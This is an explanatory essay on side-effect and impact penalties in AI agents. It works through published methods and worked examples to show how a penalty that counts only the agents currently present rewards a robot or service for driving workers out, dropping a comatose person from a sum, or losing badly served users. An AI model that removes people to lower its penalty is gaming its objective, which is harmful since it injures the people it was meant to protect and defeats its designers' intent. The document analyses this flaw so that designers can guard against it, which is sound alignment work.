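# Shrinking the set of agents an AI impact penalty tracks

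## How side-effect penalties count other agents

A side-effect penalty, also called an impact penalty, is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward for changes the agent causes beyond its task. Suppose a robot carries parts across a workshop, and its shortest route runs past three workers, who are disturbed by its loud motor. At every step, the penalty is the total of how much worse off each worker currently in the robot's view is than if the robot had stood still. The robot can lower the penalty by taking a route that disturbs the workers less, but also by keeping fewer workers in view, for instance by making one of them leave the room.

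In this scene the robot is the acting agent, and the workers are the affected agents, whom the penalty should protect. Each worker's setback is a loss, and the workers whose losses the penalty adds up form the counted set. Here the robot's software uses a current set, which it updates at each step to include only the workers it observes or models at that point. Designers could instead fix the list at the start and keep counting everyone on it, whatever happens to them. Removal means any act that takes an affected agent out of the counted set, whether by death, departure, concealment or reclassification. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a penalised agent did this, so the case for taking removal seriously rests on how the published penalties work. Most of those penalties date from 2018 to 2022.

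### Rewards, values and baselines

These penalties come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. A state is a full description of the situation, including where the robot is, where the workers are and which doors are open. In each state the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Later rewards usually count less towards the total than early ones, because a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is typically a little below 1. The value function V gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each state onwards under a given policy.

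Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split a side-effect penalty into two design choices. One is the baseline, the comparison case against which the designer measures change. The other is the deviation measure d, which turns the gap between the actual state and the baseline state into a number. At each step the agent then receives

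r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ the state after the action, b the baseline state and β the weight of the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most proposals in the literature into this form.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works well when only the agent changes the world. When other things change it too, this baseline leads to interference, in which the agent stops changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds (small worlds of square cells), agents with this baseline took a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry human could eat it.

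The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. The human eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to step in. But this baseline can lead to a different fault, called offsetting. When the task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt that would have carried it to destruction, some agents lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt, because the vase broke in the baseline.

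Stepwise inaction compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. To catch delayed effects, the designer runs both versions of the world forward with the agent idle and compares the two futures. Lindner and colleagues illustrate one drawback with an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and exposes a vase to the wind. The penalty for the broken vase applies when the agent opens the door, so closing it afterward doesn't reduce the penalty. The baseline also comes to include earlier damage, so once a worker has left the workshop, the next action is compared with doing nothing in a workshop without that worker.

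### Penalties on the acting agent's own abilities

The best-known deviation measures make no reference to other people's interests. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, starts from R(x; y), which expresses how readily the acting agent can get from state x to state y. The penalty is the average, over all states y, of

max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

that is, of how much harder each state has become to reach from the present state s than from the baseline state b. Unlike a simple test of whether the baseline is still reachable, it grows with the damage, so that breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one.

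Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. It penalises the average absolute change in how well the agent could do on each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended the method from small gridworlds to SafeLife, a test suite based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single auxiliary reward function. Across four tasks, the penalised agent caused between 28 and roughly 75 per cent of the side effects of a comparable agent without a penalty. It also earned 11 per cent more reward on the task with the most unpredictable environment. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a recent successor that lets the designer replace attainable reward with other scoring functions. This method adjusts the penalty's weight during operation, with formal guarantees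 on how often violations occur.

Turner and colleagues write that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent". Such a penalty doesn't track a set of agents, so no agent can be dropped from it. Relative reachability treats a worker much as it treats a vase. If the robot drives him away permanently, every state with him at his bench becomes unreachable, and the penalty rises. This gives him some protection against removal, provided the state description includes him. The weakness is that the penalty uses the robot's abilities in place of everyone else's. If a tall robot puts the salt on the top shelf, the penalty doesn't count a shorter person's loss of access, because the robot can still reach it.

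### Penalties on what happens to others

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) builds the interests of others directly into the reward. In its setting, the acting agent finishes its task before the others act, each with a fixed policy. The running example is a shared student kitchen. The acting agent does not know exactly what is good for whoever comes next, so the designer supplies a finite set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each.

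Until the last step the acting agent receives α₁ · r₁, where r₁ is its own reward. On reaching a terminal state s′ it receives

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where F sums up how well the others can expect to do from s′. The authors call the weights α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₂ at zero the agent is oblivious to others, and with α₁ at zero it ignores its own reward. They give three versions of F:

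- expected future return: Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- worst-case future return: the smallest V(s′) among the value functions with positive probability
- penalise negative change: Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

The expected and worst-case versions also reward the agent for making others better off than they were. Only the third version is strictly a side-effect penalty. Since min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) minus any drop from V(s₀) to V(s′), the third sum is a constant minus the expected loss relative to the starting state, as long as the set of value functions and their probabilities stay fixed.

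The choice among the three versions changes the acting agent's behaviour. In one test, six agents wanted to play with the same doll, and the acting agent had to decide where to leave it. Under the expected version, it left the doll close to the majority. Under the worst-case version, it left the doll where the distance to the farthest agent was smallest. Under the third, it left the doll where it was, because any move would have made one agent worse off.

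The kitchen experiments used the expected version with both coefficients at 1, and every action deducted one point. Alamdari and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no added term and with one whose added term reflected its own ability to do the next agent's task, an idea adapted from later work by Krakovna and co-authors. The figures are extra steps, first for the acting agent and then for the next one, compared with what each would have needed from the starting state if it ignored the other. An ∞ means the task had become impossible.

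| Added term | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Acting agent's own future ability | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Next agent's expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad case, one extra step closes the fridge and saves the remaining ingredients. The two methods differ most clearly in the peanut case, where the next cook has an allergy. Wiping the kitchen down takes one step but is not enough, so the acting agent has to disinfect it, which takes two. An agent that considers only its own abilities stops at wiping, because it has no allergy itself. The salt case is like the high shelf case, and the shorter cook needs one extra step. In the cookie case, the acting agent turns on an oven it does not need, which saves the next cook two steps.

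In these hand-built scenes, the acting agent knew the next cook's value function for certain, so the results show that the reward works when the description of others is right. Alamdari and colleagues warn that an inaccurate distribution can produce harmful behaviour. They also found that the agent may do better by never finishing if others' prospects are negative, because its reward includes those prospects only when it reaches a terminal state. They proved that this cannot happen when there is no discounting, the agent's own reward is negative at every step and some policy is sure to finish.

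*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) presents an earlier design that needs no description of other agents' values. Empathic DQN extends the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. It constructs an imaginary state in which the acting agent and the closest other agent have swapped places, and uses the acting agent's own value estimate for that state as a stand-in for the other's welfare. A selfishness weight sets the balance between the acting agent's own value and this estimate. In one experiment, a robot shares a room with a randomly wandering cat. Either can harm the other in a collision, and a harmed cat leaves the environment. More selfish robots harmed more cats and survived longer. They gained because the cat was the only danger in the room, not because its removal left fewer agents to count.

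*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of empathy with a side-effect penalty. In its gridworlds, an agent passes vats on its way to a goal, and in some layouts a person is trapped in one of the vats. In the simplest of these layouts, an agent with only the side-effect penalty left 99.7 per cent of the vats intact and rescued the person in 0.3 per cent of episodes. Adding the empathy term raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent. Empathic DQN alone rescued people reliably only when they were close to the agent's shortest path.

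In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues used symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions using explicit rules and does not learn by trial. The designer lists pairs, each made up of an agent and a goal it can reach at the start. A plan's score is the total weight of the pairs whose goal the agent can no longer reach afterwards. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on every cell it crosses, and animals cannot enter oily cells. The direct route cuts off all three animal goals. A planner that minimised the score found a plan that cut off only one, but it took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for ordinary planning.

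### Where the counted set comes from

Klassen and colleagues fix the counted set before the plan begins, so their pairs stay in the sum whatever the truck does. In one version of their method, Alamdari and colleagues also fix the set, giving each agent an index from 1 to n and its own caring coefficient. They tested it on an agent whose shortest path crossed a neighbour's garden. With a coefficient of 0 for the neighbour, the agent walked through the garden. With 1 it went round, and with 10 it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a detour. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) lets the indices stand for subgroups as well as individuals and suggests larger coefficients for those with the lowest expected returns. This changes the aggregation rule, which combines individual losses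 into one number, but not which agents are counted.

The main formula of the 2022 paper sums over possible value functions, weighted by probability, rather than over a list of people. According to the paper, the designer therefore need not commit to how many agents exist. Each value function may belong to a different agent, all of them may be guesses about a single agent, or the truth may be somewhere in between. Whether the acting agent can gain by removing someone depends on the implementation. In the published formula, the probabilities do not depend on what the acting agent does, so a person who is harmed lowers V(s′) and remains in the sum. If an engineer instead re-estimates the distribution at the end from the people still around, the sum covers only those people.

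Empathic DQN is closer to using a current set of agents from the start, because its calculation refers to the closest other agent. In the experiments, the program knew where the cat was even when the robot could not see it, so hiding from the cat would have changed nothing. The published algorithm has no step for a cat that has left the environment. Bussmann and colleagues suggest averaging over all other agents as an extension, and they name agents that "come and go" from the field of view as a complication for later work. An average over only the agents in the field of view would use a current set.

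Designers may leave some people out from the start rather than remove them later. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to increase one user's empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next, in gridworlds that also contained a bystander. The reward did not include the bystander's empowerment. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on conditions. These results show what can happen to someone whose losses the reward ignores. Yang and colleagues add that relative reachability and AUP can miss this harm, because a state may stay reachable while the bystander loses any influence over whether it comes about.

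Two recent proposals instead make the whole population part of the objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines a person's power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, and gives the AI agent an objective that aggregates this power across people and over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the same type of objective with a fair aggregate. Both replace the penalty with a goal that the agent pursues. Any total over a population and over time still needs a rule for who counts when people die or leave partway through. They can either drop out of the later terms or stay in with an assigned value.

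## When removing an agent lowers the penalty

With a current set, whether the workshop robot gains by removing a worker depends on how much it loses by doing so, how much penalty the harm would bring, and how much it would lose by avoiding the harm altogether. The argument is a derivation, mostly with invented numbers. It can show which behaviour a penalty rewards, but not that any existing system behaves that way.

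### The removal condition

Suppose the penalty is a sum, and the software draws up the counted set after each action from whoever is still there. The acting agent's total for a plan is then

R − c − β · Σ ℓⱼ

where R is the task reward, c is what the plan costs the agent in time, energy or lost reward, β is the weight of the penalty and ℓⱼ is the loss of affected agent j. The sum runs over the current set.

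If the plan harms j and leaves j in the set, the penalty takes β · ℓⱼ off the total. If the agent removes j first, that term disappears and the agent pays only the cost of removal, cⱼ. Removal therefore beats harm when

cⱼ < β · ℓⱼ

The agent could often do the task without harming j, at some extra cost d. It then prefers removing j only if cⱼ is also smaller than d.

The condition leaves out the loss that removal itself causes j, which we can call rⱼ. If the penalty still counted j after removal, the agent would prefer removing j to harming j only when cⱼ + β · rⱼ < β · ℓⱼ. This stricter condition can also hold, as when a robot asks a worker to step outside while it runs a deafening machine. Leaving takes a minute of his time and protects his hearing, so a sensible designer would want the robot to ask. The problem arises when β · ℓⱼ is larger than cⱼ but smaller than cⱼ + β · rⱼ, because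 the agent then gains from removing j only if the penalty stops counting j.

The software might instead draw up the set before each action. Then j is still in the sum during the step in which the removal happens, so the penalty includes rⱼ once. After that, j adds nothing to it. Whether this single penalty protects j depends on how often the harm would have recurred. Suppose the robot makes many trips and disturbs a worker by 2 on each, while driving him out for good means a loss of 1 for the robot and 15 for the worker. With β at 1, removal comes to 16, so the robot is better off removing him if it expects nine trips or more. Discounting makes removal less attractive. If each trip counts for 0.9 of the one before, T trips add up to 20 · (1 − 0.9^T), which passes 16 only at the sixteenth trip. The total never reaches 20, so the robot would never be better off with a removal that meant a loss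 of 20 for the worker.

Some designs give each affected agent a separate weight, as Alamdari and colleagues do with their caring coefficients. The weight multiplies agent j's loss, so a larger weight raises the penalty for harming j and, if the penalty uses the current set of agents, also raises the benefit of removing j. In their garden example, the neighbour stayed in the sum throughout. If the software had re-counted the agents, any way of removing the neighbour that lost fewer than 50 points would have scored better than building the 50-point fence.

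### Three workers and a detour

Suppose the robot's task is worth 10 points and the penalty weight is 1. On the short route, the robot's motor makes one worker lose 8 points and the other two lose 2 points each. A detour disturbs nobody, but the robot loses 6 points by taking it. The robot can also remove any worker from the set, losing 1 point for each removal.

| Plan | Cost to robot | Penalty | Total |
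|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, everyone present | 0 | 12 | −2 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Short route, worst-hit worker removed | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Short route, worst-hit and one other removed | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Short route, all three removed | 3 | 0 | 7 |

While everyone is present, the short route scores less than the 0 points for staying put. A robot that can't remove anyone would take the detour, as the designer intended. If it can remove people, clearing the room scores 3 points more than the detour.

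When the penalties are summed, the robot can decide about each worker separately. For each one, it incurs either the penalty or the deduction for removal, whichever is smaller. The total here is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, compared with 6 for the detour. If the deduction were 2 per removal, clearing the room would tie with the detour. Above 2, the detour would have the lower total, so a designer who can make the deduction large enough can restore the intended behaviour.

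Raising the penalty's weight, β, does not make the robot take the detour. When β is below 1/8, the robot takes the short route and disturbs all three workers. Between 1/8 and 1/2, it removes the worst-hit worker from the set and disturbs the other two. Above 1/2, it removes all three and scores 7, however high the weight is. The detour scores 4 at every weight, so the robot never chooses it. If no worker could leave the set, any weight above 1/2 would make the robot take the detour.

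An agent that learns by trial and error has to come across removal before it can prefer it. This is fairly easy when the penalty is a sum over agents, because each removal on the short route raises the robot's total score, whatever the order. It is harder when the robot already takes the detour and scores 4. If it tries the short route with one lightly hit worker removed, it scores −1 and has no reason to try that again. Only removing the worst-hit worker improves on the detour straight away.

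### Sum, mean and maximum

Designers can combine the losses in other ways, and the choice of aggregation rule changes which workers are worth removing.

| Workers in the set | Losses | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8, 2, 2 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Without the worst-hit | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Without one lightly hit | 8, 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Without both lightly hit | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
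| Nobody | none | 0 | undefined | undefined |

If the penalty is the sum of the workers' losses, removing any worker with a positive loss lowers it. If the penalty is the mean, removing a worker lowers it only if that worker's loss is above average. With n workers and a mean loss of m, removing worker j, whose loss is ℓⱼ, lowers the mean by (ℓⱼ − m)/(n − 1). In a group of three, removing the worst-hit worker, whose loss is 4 above the mean, lowers the penalty by 2, while removing a lightly hit worker, whose loss is 2 below the mean, raises it by 1. The effect shrinks as the group grows. In a group of 101, removing a worker whose loss is 4 above the mean lowers the penalty by only 0.04.

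Under the maximum, the robot gains only by removing the worst-hit worker, which lowers the penalty by the gap between the largest loss and the next largest. If two workers share the largest loss, removing one of them does not lower the penalty. When everyone loses the same amount, removing people lowers the mean or the maximum only if the robot removes everyone, but each removal lowers the sum. The robot can also lower the mean by bringing in people it does not disturb. A fourth worker with a loss of 0 would reduce it from 4 to 3.

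To compare the rules fairly, a designer could set the weights so that each rule gives the short route a penalty of 12 when everyone is present. This requires a weight of 3 for the mean and 1.5 for the maximum. Removing the worst-hit worker and taking the short route then has a total penalty of 5 under the sum, 3 under the mean and 6 under the maximum, while the detour's penalty is still 4. So in this example, removing the worst-hit worker is a worse choice than the detour under the mean, and a better choice under the maximum than under the sum. Removing a second worker adds one point under the sum and subtracts one under the other two rules.

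When the room is empty, the sum of losses is 0, but the mean is 0 divided by 0 and there is no largest loss. Mathematicians sometimes define the maximum of an empty set as minus infinity, which would turn the penalty into an infinite bonus. In Python, summing an empty list gives 0, but asking for its largest element stops the program with an error. A programmer who runs into that error will probably add a special case, and 0 is the natural value to choose because it is also the penalty in a full room where nobody has been harmed. Clearing the room then gives a total of 7 under all three rules. Under the mean, with its weight of 3, the value chosen for the special case determines whether the AI gains anything by removing agents.

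The worst-case formula in *Be Considerate* has the same gap, because the minimum over an empty set is usually defined as plus infinity. The problem cannot arise in the published version, because its set of value functions is fixed and nonempty.

### The value of someone who is gone

A penalty that adds up losses assigns a missing worker a loss of 0. Alamdari and colleagues' formulas instead add up how well others can expect to do, so the effect of a missing worker depends on where zero lies on that scale.

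In the kitchen example, every action costs a cook one point and a terminal state brings no further reward, so all values are zero or negative. A cook might need 8 steps to make a meal if the acting agent leaves the kitchen tidy, and 15 if it leaves a mess. Without discounting, the cook's value is then −8 or −15. A cook who is permanently gone takes no more steps, so the value is 0 if the software treats this like any other finished episode. The worst-case row assumes a second cook whose value stays at −10.

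| Formula | First cook spared | First cook harmed | First cook gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return (first cook only) | −8 | −15 | 0 |
| Worst case (with second cook) | −10 | −15 | −10 |
| Negative change (first cook only) | −8 | −15 | −8 |

Under the expected-return formula, removing the cook scores 8 points better than leaving the kitchen in perfect order. The negative-change formula takes the lower of the cook's value now and at the start, so it gives −8 whether the cook is removed or spared, and registers no loss. The worst-case formula also scores both cases the same, because the second cook now has the lowest value. Under either of these two formulas, an agent will remove the cook if cleaning up takes more effort.

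All of this can happen while the first cook's value function stays in the formula. The function returns 0, and adding 0 to a sum gives the same total as leaving the cook out. A designer who keeps a complete list of people can therefore still end up rewarding removal. To avoid this, the designer has to deliberately enter a default loss for the missing person that is at least as high as the loss that removal causes.

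The result depends on where the zero point is set. Suppose each cook also earns 20 points for a finished meal. The cook's value is then 12 if spared, 5 if harmed and 0 if gone. The expected-return formula now ranks removal last, and the negative-change formula registers a drop of 12. As long as the cook finishes the meal either way, the bonus doesn't change the cook's behaviour. A designer who only wanted to describe that behaviour could therefore have chosen either version, even though the choice reverses the acting agent's incentive to remove the cook.

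Alamdari and colleagues point out the related problem that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales, and they suggest that designers might use the caring coefficients to even them out. But a coefficient only rescales rewards and doesn't move zero. In the kitchen, a coefficient of ten turns −8 into −80 and leaves 0 unchanged, so a larger coefficient makes removal more attractive.

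Their proof shows only that, under certain conditions, the best policy eventually reaches some terminal state. A state in which the next cook is gone would qualify, so the proof does not rule out removal.

Another formula in the paper handles the removal of an agent more safely. It uses options, which are skills that an agent can begin to use only from certain states. The acting agent earns a bonus proportional to the probability that the next agent can begin its own option. A removed agent cannot begin any option, so it contributes 0, the lowest possible value.

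This protection depends on keeping the missing person's options in the distribution. In the paper's test, an agent had to decide where to leave the only key to a locked mail room. Five other agents were equally likely to want to collect a package there later. With a coefficient of 1, the agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. With a coefficient of 5, it chose a room open to four of them, and with 25, it walked to a distant common area open to all five.

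At a coefficient of 25 and ignoring discounting, the nearest room brings a bonus of 25 · 2/5 = 10 and the common area brings 25. Suppose the software recalculates the probabilities over only the remaining agents. If the three agents who cannot enter the nearest room are removed, the other two can both get the key there, so that room's bonus rises to 25. The acting agent would then prefer removing the three to making the longer walk if removal took less effort.

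Recalculating the probabilities turns the other formulas into averages too. If three equally likely cooks have values of −4, −8 and −12, and the acting agent leaves the kitchen exactly as it found it, the expected-return and negative-change formulas both give −8. If the third cook drops out and the software divides its probability equally between the other two, both formulas give −6. The agent gains 2 points because the cook it removed already had the lowest value. The negative-change formula subtracts the expected loss from a term that used to be constant but now changes when cooks are added or removed.

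### An objective built on human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* sets out Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's objective, which rewards an AI agent for the power people have. They derived it from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Whether losing a person lowers the score depends on the set of people the formula sums over, because it measures power by adding up people's lack of it.

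Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power, I, in bits. For each goal the person might have, they estimate how probable it is that the goal comes about if the person pursues it, with a discount for delay. Then they raise these numbers to a power, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits, so 2 bits correspond to four attainable goals and 0 bits to one. The combined power of a group at one moment is

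P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

where the sum runs over the people in the set and ξ, a positive number, governs how strongly the formula favours those with little power. Each person adds a positive term that grows as their power falls, and the minus sign makes a larger sum count against the agent.

With ξ = 1, each of three people at 2 bits contributes 1/4 to the sum. If one of them loses everything, the result depends on whether that person stays in the sum. These figures are derived from the formula and appear in neither paper.

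| Situation | Terms | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people at 2 bits | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.415 |
| One of them dropped from the sum | 1/4, 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The same person kept at 0 bits | 1/4, 1/4, 1 | 1.5 | −0.585 |

Dropping a second person would raise P to 2. With nobody left the sum is 0, and P becomes infinite.

One of the axioms behind the formula helps explain this result. Heitzig and Potham require that adding an all-powerful person to the group leave P unchanged, so that the agent concentrates on people who lack power. Such a person adds 0 to the sum, as does a person left out of it. Dropping people therefore has the same effect on P as making them all-powerful, though the paper does not draw this conclusion.

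The published objective does not have this flaw, because Heitzig and Potham define the set of humans as given and sum over all of it in every state. In an example from the supplement to the 2025 paper, the agent can give a person a pill that would put them into a permanent coma. In the coma, the person can attain only one goal, staying alive, and so stays in the calculation at 0 bits. If the person has about 100 attainable goals while awake, the penalty is 0.01 for each moment they are awake without the pill and 1 for each moment in the coma. A far-sighted agent then provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below roughly one in a million. If the software dropped the comatose person from the set, the penalty for each moment in the coma would be 0, and the agent would do best to provide the pill because its penalty would fall if the person took it.

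The implementation could introduce a re-count. For large populations, Heitzig and Potham suggest sampling people to train the agent's networks and approximate the sums. If the sample comes from a complete register, it includes the person at 0 bits with the right frequency, so the estimated sum accounts for them on average. If it comes only from the people present, the result depends on how the program scales the sample up. In the three-person example, a program that multiplies the average term by the original population of three gets 3 · 1/4 = 0.75, so P stays at 0.415. If it multiplies by the current population of two, it gets 0.5, and P rises to 1.

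Re-counting the set would also make the extra weight the formula gives the weakest people work against them. Suppose one person has 0 bits and two others have 2 bits each, so P is −0.585. Dropping one of the stronger two raises P to about −0.32, while dropping the weakest raises it to 1. The agent gains most from the absence of the people with the least power because their terms are the largest. A higher ξ widens the difference.

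One of the guarantees in *A Fair Objective* fails in the same way. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit of power each, so P is 0. If one person loses their last bit, P falls below 0 and stays there however much power the other gains. But if that person drops out of the sum instead, P rises to 1 even if the other gains no power.

In both papers the agent maximises its objective softly, partly because the measure will probably miss some aspects of power. It takes better actions with higher probability but does not always take the best one. Soft maximisation offers limited protection against a wrong count. Suppose the agent with the three people at 2 bits can either leave them alone or remove one for good, without any loss to itself. With the two parameters that govern caution over time and under uncertainty set to 1, and the degree of maximisation set to 5, its final value in the 2025 gridworld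 experiment, the sums in the table determine the odds. If the removed person stays in the sum at 0 bits, removal is 32 times less likely than leaving everyone alone, because the sum doubles and 2⁵ = 32. If the person drops out, removal is about 7.6 times more likely, because the sum shrinks by a factor of 1.5 and 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6.

The same problem arises over time. The objective scores a whole future by adding up a positive term for each moment and negating the sum. A future that ends early has fewer terms, so an early ending can raise the score, just as removing a person can. The coma example avoids this by letting the final state repeat forever, so there are always more terms to add. *A Fair Objective* also sketches an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then combines people. That alone does not remove the problem, because if a person's terms stop at death,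 a shorter life has fewer of them and counts as less disempowered.

The 2025 paper says that questions of population ethics and of who counts as human "might arise" in very large settings, as with any other approach to alignment. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham call such issues "likely to arise" and compare them with those in welfare theory, the branch of economics that ranks social outcomes by how well people fare. Both papers list these issues among the open questions in their conclusions and take the set of humans as an input to the formula.

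## Driving agents out of the environment

A worker can drop out of the robot's counted set by leaving the workshop. He may die, the robot may lock him out, or he may quit because the workshop has become unbearable. If the noise of the robot's ordinary work makes him quit, the robot may give up almost nothing by removing him, so the removal condition is easy to meet.

Suppose each trip on the short route again takes 8, 2 and 2 points from the three workers, and each detour takes 6 from the robot. Each trip is now worth 20 points, so the robot always has a reason to make it. The worst-hit worker quits after three trips on the short route, which lowers the penalty from 12 to 4 per trip. A robot that considers only the next trip takes the detour, because 6 is less than 12, and the worker stays. A robot that plans for thirteen trips or more takes the short route and deliberately drives the worker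 out, although no single trip looks like an attack on him. Over thirteen trips, the robot loses 76 points on the short route (three trips at 12 and ten at 4) and 78 on the detour.

If the detour instead loses the robot 13 points, even the short-sighted robot takes the short route, the worker quits as before, and the penalty falls to 4. His departure improves the robot's score but had no influence on its choice. A log of the trips would look the same in both cases, with a noisy route, a resignation and a better score. A designer can tell the cases apart by having the software keep adding 8 points per trip to the penalty for the absent worker. The planning robot would then go back to the 6-point detour, while the robot with the 13-point detour would keep taking the short route. A lockout is easier to recognise, because locking the door does nothing to deliver parts.

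### Services that lose the users they serve badly

Machine-learning services offer the best-studied version of this arithmetic. Take a speech recogniser with 100 users. For 80 of them the loss is 0.1, and for the other 20, who have an accent it handles poorly, the loss is 0.5. The average is 0.18. If half of the badly served users leave, the average becomes

(80 · 0.1 + 10 · 0.5) / 90 ≈ 0.144

though nobody is served better. To reach the same figure with everyone still there, the provider would have to cut the badly served users' loss from 0.5 to about 0.32.

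Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled how such departures build up. The expected number of users in group k at the next round is

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where Rₖ is the group's average loss, ν(Rₖ) the fraction of its users who stay, and bₖ the number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the loss rises. In the simplest version ν(R) = 1 − R, so a loss of 0.5 drives away half the group each round. If the losses never changed, each group would settle at bₖ/Rₖ users. With equal numbers of newcomers, the well-served group would end up five times as large as the other. Starting from groups of equal size, the average loss would fall from 0.3 to about 0.17 with exactly the same model.

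The model assumes that bad service makes people leave. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) provides some support for this, citing laboratory evidence that people become less willing to use a language model after seeing it make mistakes.

In practice, providers retrain their models on the users they still have, which makes the models serve a shrinking group even worse. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size, each with 1,000 newcomers per round. One decision boundary served both groups well, but the best boundary for either group alone got only half of the other group's cases right. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, found the shared boundary at first. Then one group lost a few more users through chance errors, the next model fitted the other group slightly better, and the gap widened. In most runs, the shrinking group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300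 rounds.

### Training for the worst-off group

The proposed remedy is distributionally robust optimisation, a form of worst-case training. The program minimises the average loss under the least favourable reweighting of the current users, within a set limit. The designer does not need to know who belongs to which group, only to choose α, the smallest group share worth protecting. This choice sets a limit of (1/α − 1)² on the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new weights depart from the old. A simpler form of the calculation drops every loss below a threshold and squares the amount by which the others exceed it, so that large losses dominate.

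In the simulation, this training kept accuracy stable at about 0.8. When the smaller group made up only 1 per cent of users, the model still got 75 per cent of its cases right.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English, and varied the mix. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 1,000 workers each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, then rated it and said whether they would keep using it. For the African-American English tweets, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for Standard-American English. If those retention rates and the number of newcomers stayed constant, the African-American English group would settle at twice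 the size, because 15 per cent of its users would leave each round instead of 30.

In this test, the researchers assigned the dialects to the workers, asked them about future use, and fed the answers into the retention model. The figures for satisfaction, retention and changes in group size therefore come from a simulation based on the survey answers, and nobody really left a service.

Worst-case training gives people a better reason to stay, but it still calculates its result from current users. In the speech example, suppose everyone within a group has the same loss and the designer chose α = 0.2, the badly served group's original share. The limit is then 16. The figures below, which are derived from the formula and do not appear in the paper, show how the two measures change when members of that group leave.

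| Badly served users left | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.124 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under the average, an agent gains from every departure. The worst-case loss stays the same until three quarters of the group have left, then falls steeply. Under the worst-case loss, an agent that could drive out only a few people would therefore gain nothing, but one that could drive out the whole group would gain more than under the average.

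Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a group's share stays above α if, among other conditions, its losses are low enough each round and it makes up enough of the newcomers. They note that the loss condition is hard to verify in practice. Their method also does not reliably distinguish a badly served minority from corrupted or hostile data, since both produce large losses.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, used the same kind of retention model with two groups to study whether common fairness rules prevent the slide. They considered the case where, whenever one group's share grows, the next decision rule suits that group better and the other group worse. They proved that in this case, with suitable starting numbers, a share that begins to change keeps changing in the same direction.

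In simulations with synthetic data, three popular rules all led to a population made up mostly of one group, even in some cases where the other group had more newcomers. One rule applies the same cut-off to both groups, another gives both the same rate of positive decisions, and the third equalises false positives. None of them equalised the loss that made people leave. Equalising that loss kept the groups in proportion to their newcomers. But if both groups had a loss of 0.5 and ν(R) = 1 − R, their shares could stay constant even though half of each group left every round.

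### Whether a learner will seek departures

The learners in these models minimise the loss on current users, regardless of who will come back. Their scores can improve when users leave, but the learners do not plan to drive users out.

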